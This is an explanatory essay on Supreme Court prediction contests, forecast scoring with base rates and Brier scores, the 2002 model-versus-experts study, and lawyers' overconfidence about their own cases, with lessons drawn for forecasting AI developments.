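# Lessons from contests in predicting court decisions for forecasting AI developments

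## What do court-prediction contests ask, and how are forecasts scored?

A court-prediction contest asks people or computer programs to forecast how a court will rule, and checks the forecasts against the decisions. The best-known contests concern the Supreme Court of the United States, which decides about sixty argued cases a year and publishes how each justice voted. Interest in predicting courts goes back at least to 1897, when the jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes described law from the standpoint of a "bad man" who cares only about what the courts will do to him. By the 1940s and 1950s, scholars were applying computational methods to judges' votes (Stiglitz 2026, *The Predictable Court*). In a test that drew wide attention, a statistical model competed against a panel of legal experts during the Court's 2002–3 term.

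Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) have a shorter history. People estimate, for example, when an AI system will reach a certain test score or whether a legislature will pass a law on AI by a certain date. Court forecasting has a long run of similar questions with clear answers every year, which AI forecasting mostly lacks. Court forecasting is therefore a good place to test which methods beat a simple rule. Whether the results carry over to AI depends on details of how the Court works.

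### From petition to decision

Nearly everything the Supreme Court hears is an appeal. The party that lost in a lower court, usually a federal court of appeals or a state's highest court, becomes the petitioner by filing a petition for a writ of certiorari, which asks the Court to review the case. The party that won is the respondent. In 1925 Congress gave the Court broad discretion over whether to hear most appeals, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Supreme Court's Rule of Four*. Under the Court's Rule 10, reproduced in FindLaw's *Part III. Jurisdiction on Writ of Certiorari*, the Court grants review "only for compelling reasons". Four of the nine justices must vote to take a case.

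In October Term 2024 (OT2024, which ran from October 2024 to mid-2025), the Court granted 68 of 4,021 petitions, or 1.7%, according to the Harvard Law Review's yearly tally, *The Statistics* (2025). It granted 64 of the 1,369 petitions from people who paid the filing fee and 4 of the 2,652 from people who could not afford it.

Once the Court accepts a case, both sides file written briefs, and outsiders with an interest in the result may file their own. Oral argument follows, between October and April. Each side usually gets thirty minutes, most of it spent answering the justices' questions, according to U.S. Courts' *Supreme Court Procedures*. The justices then meet in private, discuss the case and vote, with the Chief Justice going first. One member of the majority drafts the opinion. This vote is not final, since now and then a justice switches sides after reading the drafts, which can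 turn a dissent into the majority opinion. The public learns the result only when the Court releases the decision, typically by late June or early July.

The Court can affirm the ruling below, reverse it, or vacate it (set it aside, usually so that the lower court can reconsider). Forecasters generally count vacating as a reversal, because the petitioner has won something either way. A tie, possible when a justice sits out, leaves the lower ruling standing. The Court also rules on emergency requests, often without full briefing or argument, but the contests are about the argued cases. The full Court issued 133 emergency rulings in OT2025 (Vladeck 2026, *Closing the Book on OT2025*) and heard 59 cases in the ordinary way (Bomboy 2026, *The Supreme Court in Review*).

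### Why the Court reverses more often than it affirms

Of the 59 cases that reached the Court by certiorari and ended in a full opinion in OT2024, the justices reversed 31, vacated 13 and affirmed 15. The petitioner therefore won at least in part in 44 of 59, or 75%. Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates* gives a slightly lower long-run figure of 71.4% of the 1,313 cases decided since 2007.

The explanation is that the justices choose which cases to hear. If they think a lower court got a case right, they can decline to hear it and the ruling stays in force, whereas taking the case uses up one of about sixty places. So the cases they take are disproportionately ones that at least four justices suspect were wrongly decided. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, mentions a similar theory, that justices have more to gain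 by overturning rulings than by upholding them.

Other courts fit the pattern. The Texas Supreme Court, whose cases are also mostly petitions for review, reversed in 75.8% of the cases it heard and decided in 2025–26, according to Gibson Dunn's *Texas Supreme Court Statistics*. The federal courts of appeals, which have to take nearly every appeal, affirm most of the time. In Stiglitz's model of the justices' votes, the petitioner was almost sure to lose in few OT2024 cases, as one would expect if the Court screens out hopeless appeals.

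The reversal rate is not close to 100%, partly because it takes four votes to hear a case but five to decide it, so a minority of justices who want to reverse can get a case heard and then lose. The Court also takes cases to settle disagreements between two courts of appeals that have read the same law differently, and the case it picks may come from the court that read the law correctly.

The reversal rate varies by term. Ballotpedia puts it at 62.7% in OT2011 and 81.8% in OT2021, though its figures for OT2009 are inconsistent (71.1% in the text, 79.5% in the table). The rate may now be falling. In Law360's *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits*, lawyers said the justices found fault with the courts of appeals less often in OT2025, probably because appellate judges are learning what the current majority wants.

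The petitioner's success rate also depends on which cases one counts. In OT2024, the Court disposed of another 73 cases by short orders without argument, and vacated the ruling below in every one. Including them raises the rate from 75% to 89%.

### Who forecasts, and what they know at the time

The contestants are legal experts, crowds, and statistical or AI models. They are hard to compare because they often forecast at different times and with different information.

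Before oral argument, a forecaster can study the lower court's ruling, the briefs and each justice's voting record. In the 2002 contest, both the experts and the model had to make their predictions at that point. The justices' questions during argument are often revealing. Epstein notes in *Introduction to the Symposium* that the New York Times reporter Linda Greenhouse, who relied heavily on the arguments that term, predicted 12 of 16 cases correctly, with two wrong and two mixed.

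The justices' questions at oral argument can also mislead. Feldman gives the example of *Chatrie v. United States*, a 2026 case about warrants for the location data of phones near a crime scene. After the argument, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to allow the practice. The Court then ruled 6–3 that obtaining Chatrie's records was a search under the Fourth Amendment, an outcome the questioning had seemed to rule out.

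Crowds often have the most time to forecast. On FantasySCOTUS, a free online league where lawyers, students and hobbyists predict cases, players may enter a forecast at any point until the Court releases its decision. *Final Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term* (Truscott and Feldman, 2025) lists gaps between argument and decision that run from 8 days, in the case over the TikTok ban, to 197 days. A crowd that can keep revising for months has an advantage over an expert who had to answer in the autumn, so a higher score for the crowd may reflect the extra time rather than better judgement. A model's information depends on which inputs its designers choose. Stiglitz's model uses both court filings and oral argument, so it belongs with the forecasters who answer after argument.

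Contests also differ in whether forecasters predict the outcome of a case or each justice's vote. A forecaster can get most of the votes right and still get the outcome wrong. Suppose the Court reverses by 5–4, and a forecaster gets eight of the nine votes right but wrongly expects one justice in the majority to affirm. The forecaster has predicted a 5–4 affirmance. Vote-level accuracy, the share of individual votes predicted correctly, is 89%, and case-level accuracy, the share of outcomes predicted correctly, is zero.

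### How to score a forecast

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of outcomes a forecaster predicted correctly, but it doesn't account for how hard the questions were. Judging that requires a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in similar past cases. A sensible forecast starts from the base rate. For example, the website Supreme Court Report estimates each pending petition's chance of getting a hearing and compares it with a base rate of 4.1% for fee-paying petitions. It estimated a 72% chance for one recent federal government petition, more than seventeen times the base rate.

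In an invented term of ten cases, the Court reverses in cases 1 to 7 and affirms in cases 8 to 10. A law professor reads every brief, predicts reversal in cases 1 to 5 and case 8 and affirmance in the other four, and gets seven right. A neighbour who has read nothing and knows only that the Court usually reverses predicts reversal every time (the always-reverse rule) and also gets seven right. Skill over baseline is the improvement on a simple rule applied to the same questions, so the professor has zero skill over the always-reverse rule despite being 70% accurate.

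That verdict is slightly unfair to the professor, who spotted two of the three affirmances, which the neighbour could never do, but missed two reversals. Probabilities can reflect this kind of partial knowledge, and the difference between a hunch and a near-certainty, while accuracy cannot.

The usual score for probabilities is the Brier score. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An 80% forecast of a reversal scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the reversal happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, zero is perfect, and anyone who says 50% every time gets 0.25.

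A forecaster's skill is 1 minus the ratio of their Brier score to the baseline's, so it is positive when the forecaster beats the baseline and negative when they do worse. The table shows skill for the ten cases, with "70% every time" as the baseline. It also adds a law clerk who leans towards reversal in every case, but less strongly in the three that the Court affirmed.

| Forecaster | Stated chance of reversal | Cases right | Brier score | Skill over base rate |
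|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 70% in all ten | 7 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Neighbour, certain each time | 100% in all ten | 7 | 0.30 | −0.43 |
| Professor, 90% sure of each pick | 90% in six, 10% in four | 7 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| Professor, 70% sure of each pick | 70% in six, 30% in four | 7 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Clerk | 80% in cases 1–7, 60% in cases 8–10 | 7 | 0.14 | +0.35 |

Everyone has the same accuracy, but the clerk is clearly the best forecaster, despite never predicting an affirmance. The professor who is 90% sure of each pick scores no better than someone who says 50% throughout, because the three confident mistakes hurt the score exactly as much as the seven confident successes help it.

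The professor's 90% forecasts were poorly calibrated. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. In Stiglitz's example, if a well-calibrated model is 75% sure of an outcome, that outcome will occur about 75% of the time. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being skilled. The base-rate forecast in the table is perfectly calibrated, since it gave 70% each time and the Court reversed 70% of the cases, but it cannot tell one case from another. Ten cases are also far too few to judge anyone's calibration.

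Raw scores from different years are hard to compare either. Somebody who gave a 71.4% chance of reversal in every case would have had a Brier score of 0.24 in OT2011 and a better score of 0.16 in OT2021, only because the Court reversed more often in OT2021. Comparing each forecaster with a baseline on the same cases removes most of this problem, but luck still affects the results. In a term with 59 cases, a forecaster whose true accuracy is 70% will get between about 58% and 82% of cases right nineteen times out of twenty, so a lead of five or six percentage points in a single term is weak evidence of greater skill.

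### What an AI forecasting question looks like

Some questions about AI have yes-or-no answers, as court cases do, so a forecaster can put a probability on each and receive a Brier score. Here are two invented examples. Will any AI system score at least 90% on a named benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) by 31 December 2027? Will the US Congress, by the same date, enact a law requiring outside testing of the most capable AI models before release?

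Much of the work of writing an AI question goes into the resolution criteria, the written rules for settling it. For a benchmark question, the criteria must specify which version of the test counts, whether the system may use tools or try several times, and whether a company's own report of its score is enough. For a question about a law, they must specify whether a presidential order counts, and whether a statute counts if it passes in time but takes effect two years later. A court case needs few such rules because the Court announces its own judgment. Many AI questions also ask for a number or a date instead of a yes or no, such as the best score at the end of next year. Forecasters then usually give a middle estimate and a range around it, and a scorer who wants to use the Brier score has to convert the answer into yes-or-no forecasts, such as whether the score will be above 60% and whether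 it will be above 80%.

The larger difference is in who chooses the questions. The justices choose the Court's cases, and they have done so in much the same way for long enough that the reversal rate is a usable starting point. The writer of an AI question chooses the threshold and the deadline, and the answer may be an easy yes with a threshold of 60% but an easy no with one of 99%. The share of AI questions with a yes answer therefore depends on their writers' habits as well as on the technology, and there is no ready counterpart to the rule of always predicting reversal. Forecasters could assume that a trend will continue or that nothing will change before the deadline, but these assumptions can give very different answers to the same question.

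## How did a six-variable model beat legal experts in 2002?

In autumn 2002, two political scientists, Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn, and two law professors, Theodore Ruger and Pauline Kim, set out to forecast every case the Supreme Court would hear in the coming term. They collected one set of forecasts from a statistical model and another from legal experts, and posted both on a public website before oral argument. Political scientists had long forecast elections, but few had forecast court decisions, which scholars mostly explain after the fact. In *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004) argued that the best test of an explanation is whether it predicts what happens next.

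The model predicted the right outcome in 75.0% of cases and the experts in 59.1%. The result is stronger evidence that the experts did poorly than that the model did well, because always predicting "reverse" would probably have scored about the same as the model.

### Eleven trees

The team started from the 628 cases that the sitting justices had already decided together. The same nine people had served since 1994, which political scientists call a natural court. For each case the team recorded six facts that anyone could know before oral argument:

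- the federal circuit (appeals region) the case came from
- the issue area, such as civil rights or economic activity
- the type of petitioner, such as the United States, an employer or an injured person
- the type of respondent
- whether the ruling below was liberal or conservative
- whether the petitioner's argument concerned the constitutionality of a law or practice

Martin and colleagues took the issue area and the direction of the lower court's ruling from the petitioner's brief, using a standard coding scheme by the political scientist Harold Spaeth. The six variables are crude; a ruling from a state court, for instance, counts as coming from the federal circuit that contains the state. The team chose them because they were available and had a plausible connection to how the Court votes, not on the basis of a legal theory. The model doesn't use the wording of the statute, the precedents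 or the facts of the dispute.

A computer used these data to build classification trees, which are flow charts for sorting cases. The program tries the available ways of dividing past cases in two, keeps the one that best separates liberal votes from conservative ones, and then does the same inside each group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a justice voted conservatively in 60 of 100 cases, so that always guessing "conservative" gets 60 right. Dividing the cases by whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative might produce one group of 50 with 40 conservative votes and another group of 50 with 20. Guessing "conservative" in the first group and "liberal" in the second then gets 40 + 30 = 70 right. The forecast for a new case is the more common vote in the group it falls into.

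The full model had eleven trees. One predicted whether the Court would reach a unanimous liberal decision, and another whether it would reach a unanimous conservative one. If exactly one of these predicted yes, the model forecast that outcome. Otherwise, the team used the other nine trees, one for each justice, and counted the predicted votes. Some justices' trees used the predicted votes of their colleagues as inputs, since justices' votes tend to be correlated. The team chose the trees that predicted best on cases not used to fit them.

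The trees predicted liberal or conservative votes, which the team then had to translate into votes to affirm or reverse. For example, a predicted liberal vote on a conservative lower-court ruling became a vote to reverse, according to the Supreme Court Forecasting Project's website.

### O'Connor's tree and the two Michigan cases

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor sat near the ideological centre of the Court, so her vote often decided close cases. When the model did not expect a unanimous decision, it used a decision tree for O'Connor that began with the direction of the ruling below. If that ruling was liberal, the tree predicted that she would vote to reverse, regardless of the other variables. If it was conservative, the tree had further branches, one of which predicted that she would affirm rulings from the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

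*Grutter v. Bollinger* challenged the University of Michigan Law School's use of race in admissions. The Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals had sided with the school, holding that a diverse student body was a compelling interest. The team coded this as a liberal ruling on civil rights, so the tree forecast that O'Connor would vote to reverse. The team coded *Gratz v. Bollinger*, a challenge to Michigan's undergraduate admissions, the same way, and the tree made the same forecast.

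In June 2003 the Court struck down the undergraduate policy (*Gratz*), which gave minority applicants a fixed number of points, and upheld the law school's (*Grutter*), which weighed race as one factor in reading each application individually. O'Connor was in the majority both times and wrote the 5–4 opinion in *Grutter*. The tree had therefore predicted her vote correctly in *Gratz* but not in *Grutter*, where the model also got the outcome wrong.

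A better-fitted tree would not have helped, because two cases with identical values on all six variables must get the same forecast. The Michigan programmes differed in how they used race, which a person who read the briefs could see. According to *Supreme Court decisions predicted by online computer program*, from Washington University in St. Louis, the experts were right about *Gratz*, and one of them correctly predicted that the law school would win.

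The trees are also poor explanations, as Martin and colleagues acknowledge. A conservative ruling from the Second Circuit does not cause O'Connor to affirm, even though the tree uses it to predict her vote. They suspect that the pattern has to do with which cases the Court agrees to hear.

### The experts

The panel consisted of 83 volunteers, 71 of them academics and 12 appellate attorneys. By ordinary standards they knew the Court well. Of the 83, 38 had clerked for a justice, 33 held named professorships and five were current or former law school deans. The team found them by reading their work, checking their experience and asking colleagues for referrals, much as a client might look for a lawyer.

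The team planned to have three specialists forecast each case and to assign no one more than three cases. Each expert got the lower court's opinion and references to the briefs, and could consult any other source. Experts did not discuss their forecasts with others assigned to the same case, and the team promised not to reveal who had predicted what. Each expert had to predict "affirm" or "reverse" for the Court and for every justice, and could not give probabilities or predict a mixed ruling.

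The team wanted to know how the experts did as a group and had little interest in ranking them, so it is hard to tell whether practising lawyers have an edge over professors. At three cases each, the 12 attorneys could have made at most 36 of the 171 forecasts that counted. A score based on 36 forecasts has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, even ignoring that some of them concern the same cases.

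### What the forecasts got right

The Court heard argument in 76 cases that term, and the team analysed 68. It excluded three that the Court dismissed without an opinion, two in which the justices tied, and three whose results were too ambiguous to code. As usual, vacated rulings and partial reversals counted as reversals.

The code that turned the trees into forecasts contained a bug, so the forecasts first posted on the website did not match the trees. The team posted corrected forecasts, and the 75% figure is based on those. This is probably harmless, since the trees themselves don't seem to have changed. But forecasts are posted in advance so that nobody can adjust them later, and any correction weakens that safeguard a little.

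| What was forecast | Model | Experts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case outcomes, counting every expert forecast | 51 of 68 (75.0%) | 101 of 171 (59.1%) | 0.025 |
| Case outcomes, expert majority, split pairs counted as wrong | 51 of 68 (75.0%) | 40 of 68 (58.8%) | 0.067 |
| Case outcomes, expert majority, split pairs given an average result | 51 of 68 (75.0%) | 44 of 68 (64.7%) | 0.262 |
| Individual justices' votes | 400 of 600 (66.7%) | 1,015 of 1,494 (67.9%) | 0.571 |

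The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the model and the experts were really equally accurate. By convention, researchers call a gap statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

### Why the experts lost on outcomes but not on votes

The experts predicted votes 1.2 points better than the model, a gap well within what chance would produce. But they made their mistakes on the justices who mattered most. They predicted O'Connor worst of all nine justices, and did considerably worse on her than the model did. The model was also significantly better on Anthony Kennedy and William Rehnquist.

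Martin and colleagues ranked the justices from most liberal to most conservative and found that the experts were most accurate at the two ends and least accurate in the middle. This fits how the experts said they made their predictions. In a survey after each forecast, 67.5% of responses rated the justices' policy preferences on the issue as important, and 54.3% said the same of their general ideology. Knowing a justice's ideology helps much more in predicting the votes of a committed liberal or conservative than those of someone in between.

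In a 5–4 case, mispredicting O'Connor's vote alone was enough to get the outcome wrong. Other errors mattered less. For example, the model predicted that Justice John Paul Stevens would vote liberal in nearly every case. If Stevens joined a unanimous conservative ruling that the model had predicted would be 8–1, the model got one vote wrong but still predicted the outcome correctly.

The model and the experts also relied on different information. Most experts rated three of the model's six variables unimportant: the circuit (64%), the identity of the petitioner (69.1%) and the identity of the respondent (75.5%). They gave great weight to the Court's earlier opinions instead. Martin and colleagues say that lawyers learn to concentrate on a few leading cases, while the model gave equal weight to all 628. They think the broader record has predictive value that a few famous cases lack. This is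 plausible, but the contest cannot confirm it, because the model and the experts differed in many other ways.

The model's win did not surprise the political scientist Gregory Caldeira, one of four commentators in a 2004 journal symposium on the project. Epstein reports that Caldeira pointed to a long line of research in which simple formulas beat human judgment, and would have been astonished by any other result. Caldeira also suspected that people with less expertise would have made fewer errors, because novices have fewer commitments to defend and may pay more attention to evidence against their views. The 2002 contest included no novices, so it did not test this.

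The reporter Linda Greenhouse matched the model's 75% that term, but she had two advantages. She had heard the arguments, and she offered a forecast in only 16 of 27 reports on the Court, so she could skip puzzling cases, while the model and the panel had to predict every case.

### Where legal knowledge paid off

The experts did significantly better than the model in one area, "judicial power", which mostly means technical questions of court procedure. For example, in *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, a worker sued an employer in state court under a statute that allows such suits in either state or federal court. The employer moved the case to federal court, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether the statute's wording prevented that. The model forecast a 5–4 reversal, while all three experts correctly predicted that the Court would affirm 9–0.

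A dispute like this has little political content, so the direction of the lower court's ruling is little help in predicting how any justice will vote. The answer depends on the statute's text and on earlier decisions about similar wording, which a specialist has read and the six variables leave out. The experts also did relatively well on votes in federalism cases, which concern the division of power between the states and the national government.

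In *The supreme court forecasting project*, a longer account by the same team, Ruger, Kim and colleagues (2004) report that the model did particularly well on economic activity cases. In *Eldred v. Ashcroft*, a case about longer copyright terms, it correctly forecast that the Court would affirm, while both experts expected a reversal.

Suzanna Sherry, a law professor who also contributed to the symposium, used the procedure cases to dispute what many readers had concluded from the contest, that justices follow their politics rather than the law. She argued that the model did well in headline areas such as civil rights and criminal procedure, but that in these technical cases the experts predicted every justice better than the model did. On this view, law still decides many of the Court's cases, though not the ones that make the news.

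There were only eight judicial power cases, though, so each one changes the score by 12.5 percentage points. The team compared five issue areas with between five and 16 cases each, and with that many small groups, one may well favour the experts by luck. Martin and colleagues warn that these comparisons are sensitive to how one codes individual cases. The pattern is plausible, and *Breuer* shows how it could arise, but one term is weak evidence for it.

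Sherry's opponents also have a weak case, since the contest never cleanly separated law from politics. The experts were free to consider ideology, and most did. The model did not represent the law directly, but a variable like issue area may happen to capture some legal differences. Martin and colleagues rejected the law-versus-politics reading and said that the methods differed mainly in their inputs. They did conclude that in many cases an expert's ability to analyse the law is not much help in predicting the result, which seems right for 2002.

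### How solid is the gap?

Two or three experts usually forecast the same case, and they are likely to be wrong together if the Court does something unexpected. Three wrong forecasts of one case therefore provide little more evidence than one, but the p-value of 0.025 treats all 171 expert forecasts as separate pieces of evidence.

The team checked this by giving the experts one forecast per case, the majority's. That forecast was right in 40 cases and wrong in 21. In the other seven, two experts disagreed, so there was no majority. Counting those seven as wrong leaves the experts at 58.8%, almost exactly where they were before, but the p-value rises to 0.067, so the gap is about as wide and the evidence for it is weaker.

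Counting a split as a mistake is also rather harsh, because someone forced to choose between two disagreeing experts would have been right some of the time. If a third expert, about as accurate as the rest of the panel, had broken each tie, the majority would have been right in roughly 64.7% of cases. Dropping the seven tied cases gives 65.6%. Either figure cuts the model's lead to about ten points. With the 64.7% figure, the p-value is 0.262, so the lead could easily be due to luck.

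Pooling the experts' opinions therefore seems to have helped them a little, even in groups this small. In *Tiresias and the Justices*, Cherry and Rogers (2006) criticized the 2002 study for not combining its experts' knowledge as an information market would. They proposed such a market, which would reward people who follow the Court for correct forecasts and so give the well informed a reason to keep taking part. Their criticism is fair, because the study tested individual specialists and very small committees, and a large crowd of lawyers might have done better.

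The contest covered a single term, and Martin and colleagues say that a different term and a different panel might well have produced a different winner. The team did not recruit a panel for the 2003 term because, according to Washington University in St. Louis, finding the experts and collecting their forecasts was too costly and complicated. The team still used the model to forecast most of that term's important cases.

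The model could not have lasted long without new data. Cherry and Rogers note that it needed revising whenever the Court's membership changed. Rehnquist died in 2005 and O'Connor retired a few months later, which took two of the nine trees out of use. Other trees that relied on either justice's forecast vote would have needed refitting too. The same nine justices had served together for eight terms, a long time by the Court's standards, so the model had unusually good conditions, with hundreds of similar decisions by the same people to learn from. The approach remained in use after that Court, and Stiglitz has compared newer models with older ones on October Term 2024.

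### Would "always reverse" have done as well?

Martin and colleagues thought the model's success mattered more than who won the contest. But their article compares the model only with the experts, not with a simple rule.

The Court's average reversal rate in the mid-2000s was about 75%, according to the privacy law blog TeachPrivacy. If the 2002 term was average, always predicting reversal would have been right in about 51 of the 68 cases. The model also got 51 right, so it would have had no skill over that baseline.

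The reversal rate in OT2002 may not have been average, though. At the lowest and highest rates in Ballotpedia's figures since 2007, 62.7% and 81.8%, the rule would have got about 43 or 56 of the 68 cases right. So the model could have been eight cases ahead of the rule or five behind it. The team counted every partial reversal as a reversal and left out two cases in which a tied Court had affirmed, which probably raised the OT2002 rate.

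A forecaster's results can differ from the always-reverse rule's only in cases where the forecaster predicts affirmance. Each correct prediction of affirmance, such as the model's in *Eldred*, gains the forecaster one case on the rule, and each wrong one loses one. If the model and the rule tied at 51, the model's predictions of affirmance were wrong as often as they were right. Its eleven trees would then have predicted winners no better than the rule, although they did produce forecasts of individual votes, which the rule doesn't provide in the same way.

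The experts would have done better if they had always predicted reversal. This is the sturdiest finding from the 2002 contest, and it needs no statistical model. At a 75% reversal rate, and assuming the experts were spread fairly evenly over the cases, predicting reversal all 171 times would have given about 128 correct predictions. The experts were right 101 times, so their predictions of affirmance must have been wrong about 27 more times than they were right. Even at the 62.7% rate, always predicting reversal would have been right about 107 times.

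It is less clear why the experts didn't rely on the reversal rate. They may not have known it, or they may have thought they could see why their own case was an exception. An expert who reads a well-reasoned opinion from a court of appeals can easily conclude that it is correct. At least four justices chose to review it, which is evidence against that conclusion, but an expert reading a detailed brief may give that too little weight.

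### What "affirm or reverse" leaves out

Even a perfect record on these questions would leave out much of what lawyers want to know. In the two Michigan cases, a university could learn from "reversed" in *Gratz* and "affirmed" in *Grutter* that one admissions policy was struck down and another was upheld. To design its own policy, it would also need the Court's reasons, above all that it rejected fixed points but accepted individual review.

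Kim, one of the study's authors, said there was "much more to the law" than the two outcomes. Martin and colleagues write that lawyers, politicians and policy makers care at least as much about the form the law takes as about which party wins. They limited the experts to the two outcomes because the model could predict nothing else, and a comparison needed both sides to answer the same question. This may have put the experts at a disadvantage, since they could not forecast that the Court would uphold part of a ruling and reject the rest.

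They also argue that a model could in principle forecast legal reasoning. It would need a scheme for labelling the legal arguments in past cases, and different people would have to apply that scheme in the same way across many kinds of dispute. They say developing the labels is the hard part. With enough labelled cases, the same statistical methods could forecast which legal principle each justice would choose.

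## Are lawyers overconfident about their own cases?

Unlike the experts of 2002, who had no client in the cases they forecast, practising lawyers regularly forecast their own clients' cases when they decide whether to take a client, what to demand and whether to accept a settlement. They know things about these cases that outsiders don't, such as how the witnesses are likely to come across, but they also want their client to win. Researchers who compared such forecasts with the results found that the lawyers were modestly overconfident on average and badly overconfident when they felt most sure.

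### Asking lawyers for their odds

In a 1988 study, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and Willem Wagenaar asked 182 defence lawyers, about half of them in criminal practice, to think of a case that would soon go to trial. Each lawyer named a minimum goal, such as an acquittal, and estimated the chance of reaching it. The lawyers were generally overconfident, especially in the cases where they had been very confident. Slightly fewer than half of another 84 criminal defence lawyers expected lawyers to be overconfident. The study relied on the lawyers to report their own verdicts, and it could not compare the two sides because it included only defence lawyers.

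Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, put much the same question to a larger and more varied group of 481 lawyers from 44 American states, who all had a case they expected to reach trial within six to twelve months. Each lawyer named the minimum result that would count as a win, then gave the probability, from 0 to 100%, of doing at least that well. The average estimate was 64%, and 57% of the lawyers achieved this.

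Lawyers' estimates were less accurate at the extremes. The 65 lawyers who put their chance of success at 45% or less gave an average estimate of 27%, but 48% of them succeeded. Lawyers who estimated between 46% and 65% were about right. Those who gave higher estimates were too optimistic, and those who estimated 86% or more succeeded only 70% of the time, according to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*.

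The lawyers' confidence tracked their success slightly, but not enough to be useful. The published averages imply a Brier score between 0.25 and 0.27, no better than predicting a 50% chance of success in every case.

More experienced lawyers were just as overconfident. Lawyers with ten years of practice or less gave themselves a 65% chance of success and succeeded 57% of the time, while those with more than ten years gave themselves a 63% chance and succeeded 55% of the time. The side a lawyer represented mattered more.

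| Lawyer for | Lawyers | Average stated chance | Reached the goal | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiff | 182 | 65.1% | 51.6% | 13.5 |
| Civil defendant | 155 | 65.1% | 62.6% | 2.5 |
| Prosecution | 79 | 72.8% | 67.1% | 5.7 |
| Criminal defendant | 65 | 50.1% | 43.7% | 6.4 |

Only the gap for plaintiffs' lawyers is clearly larger than chance would produce in groups of this size. The study also lost 331 of the 859 lawyers who answered the first survey because the courts had postponed their trials until after the study ended. The forecasts in those slower cases may have been better or worse.

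### Turning down a settlement

A client's decision to refuse a settlement offer also reflects the lawyer's forecast. In *Let's Not Make a Deal*, Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008) collected 2,054 civil cases in California in which both sides made settlement proposals but failed to agree and went to trial or arbitration. They counted an error whenever a party did no better than the last offer it had turned down. If a defendant offered $50,000 and the jury awarded $30,000, the plaintiff's error was $20,000.

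Plaintiffs made an error in 61.2% of cases and defendants in 24.3%. In the remaining 14.5%, the award fell between the two proposals, so neither side erred. A plaintiff's error cost $43,100 on average and a defendant's cost $1.14 million. Averaged over all cases, defendants' errors cost about ten times as much as plaintiffs'.

These rates don't prove that the lawyers misjudged the odds. A plaintiff who refuses $50,000 for a one-in-three chance of $500,000 has made a reasonable bet and will regret it two times out of three. On average, the defendant's last offer was about $112,000, the plaintiff's last demand about $667,000 and the award about $536,000. Before legal costs, each side therefore did better on average by going to trial than by accepting the other's last proposal. A few huge awards drive these averages, and most plaintiffs still ended up worse off than if they had accepted the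 defendant's last offer.

Kiser and colleagues left the lawyer's years in practice, law school and firm size out of their final models because these added too little. The type of case mattered much more. Plaintiffs made an error in 81% of medical malpractice cases but in only 44% of contract cases. Error rates were high in the types of case where lawyers often work for a contingency fee, which the client pays only after a win. Kiser and colleagues suggest overconfidence may be the reason. They cite a 1998 manuscript in which lawyers on contingency fees were as confident as other lawyers but won 42% of their cases, against 56% overall.

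Lawyers also show little sign of having improved. In samples that Kiser and colleagues drew from every fifth year, plaintiffs made an error in 54% of the 1964 cases and 66% of the 2004 cases. The rate for defendants was 19% in 1964 and 20% in 2004.

### Stake, feedback and selection

Three things could explain these results: lawyers have a stake in the outcome, they rarely learn how accurate their forecasts were, and researchers mostly see the cases that did not settle.

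The best evidence on how having a stake in a case affects predictions comes from a classroom experiment. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned 391 law students to represent the government, represent the defendant or act as a justice in a mock Supreme Court hearing of an insider-trading case. Afterwards, 50% of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued against it and 40% of the justices. Most of the students had received their roles less than an hour earlier.

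Random assignment matters because lawyers can normally choose their clients, so a lawyer who thinks highly of a case may have taken it for that reason. The students did not choose their side and had no money or reputation at risk, but arguing for it was enough to shift their forecasts. Practising lawyers have a real client and can affect the result, which may lead them to underrate what they cannot control. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues contrast them with weather forecasters, who cannot affect the weather.

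Most experts on the 2002 panel had no client, so they didn't have this bias, but a company leader who forecasts the firm's own AI systems is still subject to it.

Poor feedback can affect anyone's forecasts, and it may help explain why lawyers' forecasts did not improve with experience. A lawyer may wait a year or more for a result, and if the case settles, nobody learns what a jury would have done. Lawyers also misremember their forecasts in their own favor. When Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues interviewed lawyers afterwards, without reminding them of the goals they had set, 66% said they had reached their goal, but only 57% had. Two thirds of those who had fallen short were pleased with the outcome. None of these studies varied the feedback, so this explanation is a guess, but it fits an earlier Dutch study, summarized by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues, in which lawyers who specialized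 in a field were better calibrated than general practitioners.

Lawyers can misjudge how jurors will react to a case. *How Does High Uncertainty in Accounting Estimates Impact Auditor Litigation Risk?* (Fingland, Pickerd and Piercey, 2023) summarizes a 2021 experiment on lawsuits against auditors. Acting as jurors, 218 students rated an auditor's negligence from 1 to 10, and 87 attorneys with an average of 21 years' experience predicted the ratings. When the disputed figure had its own line in the accounts, jurors rated the auditor less negligent if the figure was inherently hard to estimate (5.57 against 6.07), but the attorneys expected the opposite (4.95 against 4.72). When the accounts merged the figure with others, the uncertainty barely affected the jurors' ratings, but the attorneys again expected it to count against the auditor. Most lawsuits against auditors settle, and this mistake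 would lead attorneys to settle for too much.

An expert without a client has the same problem if the answer comes late or never, or if the expert never wrote down a probability to check. Supreme Court forecasters have an advantage because nearly every argued case is publicly decided within months.

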